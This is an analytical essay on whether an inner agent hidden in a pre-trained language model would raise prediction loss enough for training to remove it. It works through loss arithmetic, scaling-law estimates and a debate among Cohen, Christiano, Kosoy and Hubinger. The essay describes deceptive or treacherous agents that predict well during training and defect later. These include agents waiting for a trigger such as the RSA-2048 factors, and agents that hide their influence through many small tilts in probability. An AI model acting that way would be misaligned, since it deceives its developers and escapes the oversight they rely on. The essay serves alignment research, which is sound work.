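# Would an inner agent cost a predictor prediction loss?

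## Predictors, inner agents and the argument from cost

The argument from cost is an AI safety argument about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train these networks to predict text. Some researchers worry that such a network could come to contain an agent with its own goals, which might later steer what the network writes. Proponents of the argument from cost reply that the agent would make the network a worse predictor, so training would remove it. Whether they are right depends on how much the agent would worsen prediction, how much it might improve it, and how sensitive training is to the difference.

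### Prediction on a fixed text

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first phase of its training, it receives the opening of a stored document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that did come next. Developers ultimately want more than a predictor, but predicting well requires a lot of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a model needs a way to multiply in order to continue a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?"

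The score is the prediction loss: the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t).

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model assigned them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. They contribute 0.693, 1.386, 0.223 and 2.303 nats. The sum is 4.605 nats, so the prediction loss is 1.151 nats per token. Half of the total comes from the token with probability 0.1. Doubling a token's probability reduces its contribution by 0.693 nats, whether the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.25 to 0.5.

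Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. When a document reports the toss of a fair coin, a model does best by assigning heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. Its loss is then 0.693 nats, and any other split gives a higher loss on average.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each of the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes), the program calculates how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with a new batch of text. Because this is a local search, it can miss a better network if every path there leads through worse ones. It also adjusts parameters only according to their effect on the loss, so if small changes to a parameter don't affect the loss, its gradient is zero and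 the step doesn't change it.

The training text is fixed, and the program supplies the true next token whatever the model predicts, so a prediction cannot change what the model will have to predict later. In a transformer, the usual design, computation done at one token can help with later ones, but the model's output probabilities cannot. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call training "consequence-invariant" when its updates depend only on fixed data and prior assumptions, and never on a prediction's effects in the world. If an agent shaded its predictions to influence events, such training would not reward it for the influence.

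### What counts as an inner agent

The usual starting point is the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Gradient descent fits the definition because it searches through parameter settings. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one the developers trained it on.

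The definition concerns the network's internal algorithm, not its results. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself does no searching. Similarly, a network's low prediction loss does not show that it pursues low loss, or anything at all. The title of Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar point, that the training task does not settle what goes on inside the network.

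Here, an inner agent is a part of the trained model that chooses its outputs by how well they serve a goal of its own. A plain predictor is a model whose computation serves only to estimate what comes next. Whether a model uses search does not determine whether it contains an inner agent. For example, a small one-layer transformer, trained on sequences that follow a linear rule, can learn to fit that rule by running a step of gradient descent within its computation. Some would call this an optimizer. Others object that the term means little unless one could swap in a different objective. On either view, the network is a plain predictor because the fitting serves the estimate.

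Calling an inner agent "part" of a predictor can also mislead. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues used "mesa-optimizer" to mean the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, and warned against picturing it as a subagent within the network. One could in principle count and delete the parameters of a self-contained subagent, but an agent spread through the network would share most of its machinery with prediction, so it is much less clear what deleting it would save.

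Simulated characters are a different case. Marks and colleagues give the opening of a story in which Linda hopes that her former colleague David will recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David secretly wants the job himself and writes a lukewarm reference. David has goals and acts on them because that is a plausible way for the story to continue. *No, really, it predicts next tokens* gives a more extreme example, in which a model will be shut off forever unless its next token is "no", and the model contains this knowledge. According to the essay, if the character being simulated would sing a line of a pop song at that moment, the model outputs the first token of the song. The essay calls such characters masks and argues that they can have goals while the model predicts next tokens.

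One critic of the essay replied that a character's abilities are really the model's. If someone playing "John" finds the best move in a chess position, the person playing him is good at chess. That is true, so a network that only ever simulates planners may contain machinery for planning. The distinction between a predictor and an agent still holds, because it depends on whether an output is chosen because the text makes it likely or because it serves a goal that the text did not supply. Marks and colleagues discuss at length whether chatbots have agency beyond their characters, but they set aside the view that a network fresh from pre-training is already an agent using a predictor for its own ends. The argument from cost is meant to show that this view is false.

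### The premises

Stated in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A model's capacity is limited: it has a fixed number of parameters and can do only so much computation for each token.
2. An inner agent takes up some of that capacity, or makes the outputs depart from the data, or does both.
3. Either of these raises the prediction loss above what the same network would reach as a plain predictor.
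4. Training removes whatever raises the prediction loss.

Therefore a network trained for long enough on prediction alone will contain no inner agent.

In premise 2, a departure from the data is a prediction that differs from the model's best estimate because the difference serves a goal. Ordinary errors are not departures in this sense.

Premise 1 is true of every real network, but it helps the argument less than one might expect. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) agrees that a size limit pushes training to "squeeze out" as much performance as it can, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. A tight limit favors compact solutions, and search is compact. For example, a general routine for finding paths through mazes is shorter than a list of every turn in one huge maze. The paper conjectures that pressure for short descriptions favors learned optimizers and that pressure for fast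 computation disfavors them, so it matters whether size or computation time is scarce.

The forum post *Open question* gave an early statement of the capacity side of premises 2 and 3. It asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a prediction problem could be a "daemon", a goal-directed reasoner that predicts well because it has realized that only good predictors survive. The post conjectured that it could not. If the daemon works through the question "Should I predict well?" and always arrives at yes, a smaller circuit could start from yes and skip the reasoning. The post added two cautions. First, realistic training strongly favors simplicity and does not select for efficiency alone. Second, a daemon could be so entangled with the rest of the circuit that no efficient procedure would extract the smaller one. The second caution also bears on premise 4. Gradient descent has to be efficient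 to be usable, so a better network may exist that training cannot reach.

The clearest informal argument for the distortion side is in *No, really, it predicts next tokens*. It argues that training has optimized every part of the network to contribute to prediction, so a learned optimizer that pulls the output away from prediction is unlikely to exist. The essay limits this claim to models trained offline by a single optimization process, and expresses less confidence about systems that learn by interacting with the world. Bengio and colleagues make a related, more formal argument about their proposed system, a predictor that writes out explanations. They argue that a dangerous optimizer hidden in it must either show up in those explanations or keep up a coherent pattern of wrong predictions, which would raise its loss.

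### Four kinds of inner agent

The premises cover inner agents in general, but different kinds could affect the loss in very different ways. Sorting them by how they affect predictions on the training text, regardless of their goals, shows which kinds the argument firmly applies to.

**Agents that distort predictions now.** Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, list several structures that a language model might have inside, including two kinds of agent that would distort its predictions. One pursues a proxy such as grammatical correctness. It will mispredict every ungrammatical sentence in the data, and they expect further training to correct this. The other cares about its long-run accuracy and would give a poor prediction now to make later ones easier. On a fixed text, a poor prediction can't make later ones easier, so it only increases the agent's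 loss.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows what a distortion can look like. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a person promises to set a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, then had the model predict how the coin landed. It gave heads 88 percent and tails 1 percent. Over 50 variants, its predictions systematically favored the outcome it preferred, whereas the pre-trained network Anthropic had built it from typically stayed near 50 percent. The bias therefore came from later training, which rewards things other than prediction. It doesn't require a hidden agent, since the traits of the chatbot's usual character may be affecting how the model predicts other text. The result is mildly reassuring about the pre-trained network, though 50 similar prompts are a narrow test.

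Premise 3 is most secure for distorting agents. The remaining doubt is about premise 4, and it applies only to small or rare distortions. For example, an agent that departs from the data on one token in a billion hardly changes the average loss over all tokens.

**Idle agents.** Idle machinery is any part of a network that does not change the network's predictions on the training data. An agent would be idle if it acted only on inputs it recognized as unlike anything in training, and otherwise passed the predictor's estimate through unchanged. Deleting it would not change the training loss. Premise 3 then holds only if the network had a better use for the capacity. Premise 4 is doubtful as well, because gradient descent does not change parameters that have no effect on the loss, though weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, may still gradually remove them.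 However, such an agent is rarely completely idle, because its check for unusual inputs has to run on every input, which uses computation.

**Agents that predict well as a means.** Hubinger and colleagues observed in a 2023 footnote that an agent whose goal is something other than prediction can either lose accuracy by trying to do something else or predict well in order to stay in the training process. The second kind is an instrumental predictor, which the literature discusses as deceptive alignment. It does not depart from the data during training, so half of premise 2 does not apply to it, and the argument rests only on the claim that the agent takes up extra capacity. That claim is also open to question. Hubinger and colleagues note that such an agent can work out at run time what good prediction requires, whereas other models must have something about the prediction goal built in. They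 think this saves little capacity, because the prediction goal is so simple. But if it saves any, an instrumental predictor does not obviously take up more capacity than a plain predictor.

No model can simulate the entire world to predict the next post on a web forum, so it has to pick out what is relevant and focus its computation there. The 2023 paper on predictive models therefore argues that all competent predictors probably need some planning machinery to manage their own resources, and accepts that this makes them mesa-optimizers "in some capacity". The 2019 paper adds that a network which can reason about how people pursue goals could reuse the same machinery to pursue goals itself. If an agent's machinery also does the predicting, premise 3 may be backwards, since removing that machinery would raise the loss.

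In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter distinguish useful machinery from an agent with its own goal. They consider a subagent that directs a predictor's attention, and argue that we should expect it to have a given property only to the extent that the property helps the predictor. Working out what happens in the world after the prediction is finished would be wasted effort. This applies the argument from cost to the subagent's goal rather than its machinery. The argument is harder to make for a goal, because adding one to planning machinery that is already there might add very little prediction loss.

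### The order of the accounts

An assessment of the argument should start with the distortions, because the loss formula shows how much loss they add without any knowledge of the network's insides. The next step is to estimate how much loss the agent adds by using up capacity, which requires evidence about how much the loss falls when a network has more parameters or computation. Any improvement the agent's machinery makes to prediction must then be subtracted from these two increases, since training responds only to the net effect. The net effect will look worst for agents that distort, so the more important comparison is between a plain predictor and an instrumental predictor that gives the same answers. The last question is whether gradient descent and weight decay really do remove an agent that leaves the network slightly worse off.

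## Working out what a departure from the data costs

How much a departure adds to the prediction loss depends only on the probabilities the model gave the tokens and the probabilities with which they really occur.

### Splitting the loss

Take one context, meaning all the tokens so far, and let p(x) be the true probability that token x comes next. "True" refers to the source of the text: if the same context came up many times, x would follow it in a share p(x) of the cases. The model gives x the probability q(x). When x comes up, it contributes ln(1/q(x)) to the loss, so the expected loss in this context is

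Σ p(x) ln(1/q(x)) = Σ p(x) ln(1/p(x)) + Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

The two sides are equal because ln(1/q) = ln(1/p) + ln(p/q). The first sum on the right is the entropy of the data. It doesn't contain q, so no model can change it, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats it as a lower bound on any model's loss. The second sum, which is the only part training can reduce, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, or "divergence" for short.

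The divergence is never negative. For any positive number u, ln u is at most u − 1, and the two are equal only at u = 1. Setting u = q(x)/p(x) gives

Σ p(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)) ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) = 0,

and the left side is the divergence with its sign reversed. The divergence is zero only if the model gives every token its true probability. For a fair coin, a model that gives heads 60 percent has 0.693 nats of entropy and 0.020 nats of divergence.

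The loss on a whole text averages such terms over all its contexts. Since no divergence is negative, accuracy in one place can't cancel a departure in another. But a departure is hard to see in the loss. As *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out, we can't tell from the loss on a single word how much of it is entropy and how much is excess. If the loss on a word is 3 nats, the word may have been surprising, or the model may have given it too low a probability.

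A departure is measured from the model's best estimate, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the best estimate for a token is 40 percent, the true probability is 50 percent, and an agent pushes the output to 50 percent for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The push lowers the expected loss by 0.020 nats, but only by luck. By the model's own estimate, every departure raises the expected loss. If an agent's pushes reliably improved the predictions, then 40 percent was not the best estimate the network could make. The calculations below assume that the best estimate is correct.

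### Two worked cases

Suppose a token has a true probability of 1 percent and the model gives it 50 percent, shrinking all the other tokens' probabilities in proportion. The token comes next one time in a hundred, and the model's loss is then 3.912 nats lower than if it had used the true probabilities. The other 99 times, the loss is higher by ln(0.99/0.50) = 0.683 nats. On average, this raises the loss by 0.99 × 0.683 − 0.01 × 3.912 = 0.637 nats each time the model does it.

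If the departure happens once per million tokens, the average loss rises by about 0.00000064 nats per token. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.458 on held-out text for its largest baseline, a standard transformer with about 1.7 billion parameters. The departure would have to occur about once every 640 tokens to raise that loss by 0.001, so a developer watching the loss curve would not notice it at once per million.

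Over a training run of ten trillion tokens, though, the same departure occurs ten million times and adds a total of about 6 million nats to the loss. Whether the average or the total matters depends on how the learner uses the evidence. Gradient descent processes the text in batches, and in the experiments by Monea and colleagues each batch held about 400,000 tokens. At that size, the departure would occur about once every two and a half batches and add less than two millionths of a nat to the average loss of the batch containing it. The push against the departure would therefore be weak, but it would recur throughout training.

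Now suppose the true probability is 50 percent and the model gives 51. The price is 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.51) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.49), or 0.0002 nats. The tilt is 49 times smaller than in the first case, but the price is about 3,000 times smaller. For a small tilt δ on a token with true probability p, the divergence is approximately

δ² / (2p(1 − p)).

The square appears because the loss is at its minimum when the model gives the true probability. The slope there is zero, so a small departure in either direction barely raises the loss, and doubling the departure quadruples the increase. The formula also shows that a departure of the same size raises the loss more for rare tokens. Moving a token's probability from 1 to 2 percent adds about 16 times as much loss as moving one from 50 to 51 percent.

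| True probability | Probability given | Price each time (nats) | Total over ten trillion tokens, at one per million (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.0002 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.020 | 204,000 |
| 50% | 99% | 1.61 | 16 million |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0031 | 31,000 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.637 | 6.4 million |
| 1% | 99% | 4.50 | 45 million |

A tilt's influence on text the model later writes grows only in proportion to the tilt's size. Ten tilts of one point each change how often a token appears by as much as one tilt of ten points, but add a tenth as much loss in total. An agent that wanted influence at the lowest loss would therefore make many small tilts rather than a few large ones. So premise 3 of the argument from cost holds for every departure on the training text, but a departure can raise the loss by an arbitrarily small amount.

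### Tilting one prediction to ease the next

Training adds up the loss over a whole sequence, but on a fixed text, a predictor can't make later predictions easier by making a worse one now. An example shows how much loss it would add by trying.

Suppose the next token is A or B with equal probability. After A, the following token is certain. After B, it is one of eight equally likely tokens, with an entropy of ln 8 = 2.079 nats. An accurate model has an expected loss of 0.693 nats on the first token and 1.040 on the second. If the model instead gives A a probability of 90 percent, its expected loss on the first token rises to 1.204. Its loss on the second stays at 1.040, because B still appears half the time in the data. The change therefore raises the total expected loss by 0.511 nats. If the text were sampled from the model, the change would help, because B would appear only one time in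 ten and the expected loss on the second token would fall to 0.208.

The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls training on human text "consequence-blind", its term for the consequence-invariance described earlier. In a comment on the post, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld gives a toy model that separates what training rewards from what it doesn't. One component reads an input and passes a summary to two predictors. The first predicts one item from the summary, and the second predicts the next item from the summary and the true first item. Suppose the items are the tenth and eleventh Fibonacci numbers, 55 and 89, and the second predictor is too small to work out 89 unaided. The first predictor could pass it a hint by answering 55.0000000000034, since 34 is the Fibonacci number before 55 and 34 + 55 = 89. Training does not produce such answers, because the second predictor receives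 the true 55 from the data and the extra digits only make the first answer less accurate.

But training adjusts the shared component to help both predictions, so if the component's size is limited, training will reduce accuracy on the first item when that helps enough with the second. A transformer has the same conflict at every token. The activations at one position (the numbers the network computes there) feed the prediction of the next token, and later positions also use them through attention. The gradient at each position therefore combines the loss on the next token with the losses on later ones.

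Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested whether transformers use this channel. In an artificial task, each position received a random number, and an occasional answer depended on the sines of multiples of the ten preceding numbers. A normally trained model computed each sine when the number arrived, before it was needed, even when only 1 percent of the answers depended on the sines. When the researchers blocked the gradients from later positions to earlier ones, the model did little better than one that always answers zero (an error of 1.10 against 1.26), while normal training brought the error down to 0.096. On natural language, blocking these gradients barely hurt a model the size of GPT-2 but noticeably hurt one with 2.8 billion parameters. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features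 in Next-Token Predictors*, found the same channel in a network trained on the board game Othello. The losses at later moves helped the network learn to represent squares that had no bearing on the next legal move.

Monea and colleagues measured the conflict by giving the transformer a separate step for each prediction, so that the activations stored for later tokens no longer had to serve the current prediction too. At five sizes from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, this lowered the loss by 0.042 to 0.068 nats per token. Part of the gain came from the additional computation, since a control with the same extra step but no separation got much of the improvement. The separated design still beat the control by about 0.02 nats per token at every size. Most of these results come from single training runs, but three repeated runs at one size confirmed the gap.

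So a transformer does make somewhat worse predictions at some tokens to improve later ones, and the resulting increase in loss is tens of thousands of times larger than the average increase from the one-in-a-million departure. This is still not a departure from the data, because the network outputs its best estimate after using some of its limited computation for later tokens. Nothing pushes that estimate toward A because the text after A would be easier to predict. An unexpectedly poor prediction at one token is therefore weak evidence of an agent.

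The reasoning depends on the text being independent of the model. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* warns that this partly breaks down when developers train models on text that models wrote, and leaves open what follows. Once such text is in a stored corpus, it is as fixed as any other text, and tilting a prediction about it raises the loss by the same amount. The calculation changes if the training program generates new text from the model as it learns. In the extreme case, where the model's prediction determines the text, A appears 90 percent of the time if the model gives it a probability of 90 percent. The divergence is then zero, as it would be for any other percentage.

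### The same price in Bayesian terms

Gradient descent keeps one network and adjusts it. An idealized Bayesian learner keeps many complete predictors, called hypotheses, and shifts weight among them as the text comes in. Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight. The learner multiplies this by the probability that the hypothesis gave to each token that appeared, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one. Before the rescaling,

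ln(weight) = ln(prior weight) − total loss in nats.

Every nat of loss divides a hypothesis's weight by about 2.72, and the total counts rather than the average.

Suppose one hypothesis is accurate, and a second copies it except on certain occasions, when it gives 50 percent to a token whose true probability is 1 percent. On 99 of 100 such occasions, another token appears and the copy's weight relative to the accurate hypothesis falls by about half. On the remaining one, it rises fiftyfold. The natural logarithm of this ratio falls by 0.637 per departure on average. One departure does the copy little harm, but the losses accumulate. Even if the copy started with 2^100 times the weight of the accurate hypothesis, about 109 departures would use up that lead on average. At one departure per million tokens, this would take about 109 million tokens, a tiny part of a modern training run.

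Before its first departure, however, the copy has lost nothing, because the two hypotheses have assigned identical probabilities to every token. No amount of text can distinguish them until then. An instrumental predictor that waited until after training to depart would keep all of its prior weight. The first evidence against it would come with the departure itself, which is too late if a single departure can do serious damage.

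### A learner that asks before it acts

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a Bayesian learner that deals with late departures by asking for help. It tries to imitate a demonstrator, such as a person. This is harder than predicting a stored text, because the learner's actions change what it sees next and the environment never resets after a mistake. At each step the learner does the following.

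1. It ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by weight and keeps a top set. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α, a small number.
2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to that action.
3. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and with the probability left over it asks the demonstrator to choose. It updates the weights only on the demonstrator's choices.

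Suppose the top set contains an accurate hypothesis, which gives a harmful action 1 percent probability and a harmless one 99 percent, and a departing hypothesis, which gives them 50 percent each. The learner takes the harmful action with probability 1 percent, takes the harmless one with probability 50 percent, and asks the demonstrator with probability 49 percent. The departing hypothesis doesn't make the harmful action more likely. As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, the learner never takes an action on its own with higher probability than the demonstrator would. A departing hypothesis can only make the learner ask, and the answer will usually be evidence against that hypothesis.

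A learner that always asked would be safe and useless, so the paper also bounds the asking. Let θ be the probability of a question at a given step, |A| the number of possible actions, and w the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Then the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Because this sum is finite, the probability of asking tends to zero, although the learner may never stop asking entirely. The true hypothesis stays in the top set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, so α has to be well below w. If the designers set α to a fixed fraction of w, the bound grows as 1/w⁴, which Cohen and colleagues call a weakness. They also prove that a harmful event is unlikely with the learner acting if it would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout.

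"Sufficiently" is a strict requirement. Suppose there are two actions and a thousand steps, the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 1 percent, and α is one hundredth of that weight. The formula then gives a probability below one only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability under about e^(−17,000,000), so it gives no information about likelier events.

The learner may do much better than the theorems guarantee. In a toy example, it chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency and considers about half a million hypotheses about how the human agent chooses. Over 32,768 steps, about three eighths of which bring a request, it asked about 487 times on average in 20 runs, and no client left. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, the theorem on asking allows a sum of about 2 × 10^50 for the same case. But the example is small, and the true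 hypothesis is among those the learner considers. The theorems also assume that the true hypothesis is included, which the paper acknowledges is often unrealistic.

### How many questions it would take

Cohen presented the result on a forum under the title *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, as a bound on what learned optimizers could accomplish. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied with a hard case in which a learner has N hypotheses about a human, one of them correct, and faces N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On each decision, either all but one of the wrong hypotheses predict correctly, or all the wrong hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction. The learner doesn't know in advance which kind of decision it faces, so it apparently has to ask the human every time. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, each has a prior weight of 1/N,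 so the number of questions grows as one over the correct hypothesis's prior weight. For a detailed model of a person, that weight would be astronomically small.

Cohen accepted this and added that the bound in the paper is worse still. A predictor that uses the weighted average of all hypotheses makes a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, but one that uses the single best hypothesis can make as many as 1/w errors. Christiano's case is an example, because each wrong hypothesis errs at a different moment, so each error rules out only one.

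Cohen expected real learning to go differently, because most wrong hypotheses are wrong about nearly everything. Cohen guessed that if the first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses with more prior weight than the truth would have predicted something else. While this continues, each observation removes a large share of them, and the number of questions grows only logarithmically. The surviving hypotheses can predict correctly but depart from the data on purpose. From then on, the relevant quantity is the weight of these treacherous hypotheses relative to that of the truth.

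Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm that makes this precise for a simple case with two possible answers, where each hypothesis predicts one answer with certainty. She assumes that the treacherous hypotheses have a combined prior weight of at most ε and that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ. The learner starts by dropping every hypothesis with weight below δ. It answers by itself when the hypotheses predicting one answer outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε, or when all remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise, it asks for the answer. While the remaining weight is much larger than ε, each question removes about half of it. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis, and only about ε/δ of them can be left. If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, the learner asks roughly ten questions in the first phase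 and up to about a thousand in the second.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for a human who behaves deterministically, but he doubted that ε/δ is small. If a model takes a trillion bits to specify, he wouldn't be surprised if the intended one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. The ratio would then be about 2^100, or 10^30, and no one can answer that many questions. Cohen's best guess was that the intended model needs fewer bits, because a treacherous one has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a longer one and run it. The theorem can't resolve this dispute because it doesn't determine which model is simpler.

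Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about timing. Cohen argued that treacherous hypotheses would tend to choose the same few valuable moments, so one question would expose many of them together. He reasoned that spreading out would exhaust the human's patience, but that this would benefit all of them equally, so no single hypothesis would gain by taking a worse moment. Christiano replied that a billion competent hypotheses facing a learner that will ask a billion questions should do at least about as well as the billionth-best opportunity allows. Cohen objected that the learner doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous, because disagreement among the hypotheses triggers the question. This seems right as long as the true hypothesis stays in the top set, but it doesn't reduce the number of questions if the treacherous hypotheses spread out.

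### Gradient descent is not this learner

A different objection to the paper came from Evan Hubinger, lead author of "Risks from Learned Optimization". Hubinger first thought the paper assumed the problem away by making the trained model a perfect Bayesian, but withdrew this after seeing that the Bayesian updating represents the training process. Real training, however, is a local search that ends with a single network, because this takes far less computation than tracking every hypothesis. At best it resembles picking the one hypothesis with the most weight. It has no top set of hypotheses that could disagree, and no one has proved error bounds for it like those in the paper.

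Cohen agreed that neural networks lack such bounds and that this makes them the harder case, but replied that the bounds are what constrain learned optimizers, so one could look for learning methods that have them. Cohen suggested gated linear networks, which learn without passing gradients back through their layers, as a possible building block. Kosoy thought that Hubinger drew too sharp a distinction, since any effective learning method should approximate Bayesian learning to some degree. Kosoy added that developers could obtain something like a top set by training several networks from different random starting points. Hubinger doubted this would work, because networks from the same training process tend to behave alike. If they all contained the same kind of agent, they might all depart from the data together, and no disagreement would trigger a question.

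Hubinger's objection carries more weight on the narrow question of whether training removes agents. Ordinary pre-training has no step for asking questions or for comparing hypotheses before acting. The theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, a learner could make a departure harmless by turning it into a question, but it gives no reason to think that gradient descent does so.

### Departures outside the training data

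A departure from the data adds to the average loss in proportion to how often it occurs. If a predictor raised a token's probability from 1 to 50 percent once in ten trillion tokens, this would add 0.64 nats to the total loss over a run of that length. If the occasion for a departure never arises in training, the departure adds nothing to the training loss, however extreme it is.

Hubinger's example of such an occasion involves RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that is the product of two secret primes. A network could behave perfectly until it read the two factors. Checking them takes one multiplication, but developers who don't know the factors can't write a test that contains them. Hubinger used the example to argue that testing with adversarial inputs, which are designed to provoke bad behavior, cannot rule out an agent that waits for this kind of signal. More ordinary signals are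 also possible, since a network that reads recent text could work out the date or whether its developers still monitor it.

Kosoy's answer was to remove the difference between training and use. If developers trained a predictor on randomly drawn artificial worlds, and the real world were like one more draw, an agent could not tell which world was real. Running the predictor in n such worlds, each for as long as its intended use, would reduce the chance of a failure to around 1/n. Hubinger replied that any competitive system will have access to real text, which reveals a lot about where and when the system is running.

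Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by never ending training. Their learner can still ask the demonstrator years into its use, so a departure on a new kind of input is subject to the same check as one on the first day. A standard language model has no such check once its developers have fixed its parameters. If an idle agent increases prediction loss at all, it must do so through the parameters and computation it uses.

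## Working out what an agent costs in parameters and computation

Researchers have measured how much the loss falls as networks grow. We can use the same measurements to estimate how much the loss rises when an agent takes up part of a network.

### The price of one percent of the parameters

A scaling law is a formula for a network's loss as a function of its size and the amount of text it trained on. Researchers fit it to the results of many training runs. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla:

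L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, so it is an estimate of the entropy of text. The A term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the B term is the loss due to limited data. The DeepMind team fitted the five constants to the observed losses, using an error measure that gives outlying runs less influence than squared error does. They got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

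Only the A term depends on N. For 70 billion parameters, N^0.34 is about 4,868, so the term is 406.4/4,868 = 0.08349 nats. Now suppose an agent takes 1 percent of the parameters and leaves the other 69.3 billion for prediction. The term becomes

0.08349 × 0.99^(−0.34) = 0.08349 × 1.00342 = 0.08377.

The difference is about 0.0003 nats per token. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a total loss of 1.937 nats, so the agent raises it by about 0.015 percent. When the agent takes only a small share f of the parameters, the price is approximately

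f · α · A/N^α,

so half the share costs half as much. This differs from the price of a tilted prediction, which falls with the square of the tilt.

We can use the B term to work out how much additional training text would make up for the agent. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses a fitted formula in the same way to work out how many tokens each of three network architectures needs to reach a given loss.

| Share of a 70-billion-parameter model | Parameters | Added loss (nats per token) | Additional training tokens that would offset it |
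|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 billion | 0.0030 | 97 billion |
| 1% | 700 million | 0.00029 | 9 billion |
| 0.1% | 70 million | 0.000028 | 870 million |
| One millionth | 70,000 | 0.000000028 | 870,000 |

Giving one percent of the parameters to an agent raises the average loss more than rare departures from accurate prediction would. Raising a token's probability from 1 to 50 percent adds 0.637 nats, and the agent would have to do this about once every 2,200 tokens to raise the average loss as much. But the increase from losing the parameters is small compared with the effect of ordinary design choices. Monea and colleagues lowered the loss by 0.02 nats, about 70 times as much, by separating the activations used for the current prediction from those stored for later tokens.

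The added loss also depends on the size of the model. In a model with a trillion parameters, the formula gives about 0.0001 nats for an agent that takes up 1 percent of the parameters. If the agent's size is fixed, the added loss falls much faster as the model grows, because the agent takes up a smaller share of the parameters and a given share adds less loss. An agent of 700 million parameters adds 0.0003 nats in the smaller model and about 0.000008 in the larger one, a fall by a factor of 35.

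### How reliable the estimate is

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the same formula to 245 data points from the Chinchilla experiments and gets A = 477.82, B = 2143.62, E = 1.8172, α = 0.3473 and β = 0.3672. For 70 billion parameters, the A term is now 477.82/5,841 = 0.08180 nats. Removing 1 percent of the parameters multiplies this term by 1.0035, which again adds about 0.0003 nats to the loss. The two fits give the same increase to two significant digits, although their constants differ. The extra training data needed to offset the increase rises from about 9 billion tokens to about 15 billion, because the new fit has a smaller data term.

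This checks the fitting but not the data, since both fits use the same experiments. The formula itself may also be wrong. In a test reported with the 2026 fit, two standard regression methods that assume no particular formula predicted a held-out fifth of the data points better than the Chinchilla formula did. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests extrapolation to runs that used up to 50 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. The Chinchilla formula matched the data well when it was fitted to all the runs, but its predictions got worse the further it had to extrapolate. The original experiments went up to about 16 billion parameters, so even the figure for 70 billion is an extrapolation, and the figure for a trillion is a much longer one.

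The estimated increase in loss also depends on which training runs are used for the fit. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports a fitted A of 239 for models trained on Wikipedia with one selection of runs and 4.26 million with another. If model size and data rise together from run to run, a fit can't separate their effects on the loss. The estimated increase doesn't change in proportion to A, because α can shift to compensate. Still, the second digit of 0.00029 is unreliable. If the true increase were ten times larger, giving 1 percent of the parameters to an agent would raise the loss by about 0.003 nats, which is still a small fraction of the total.

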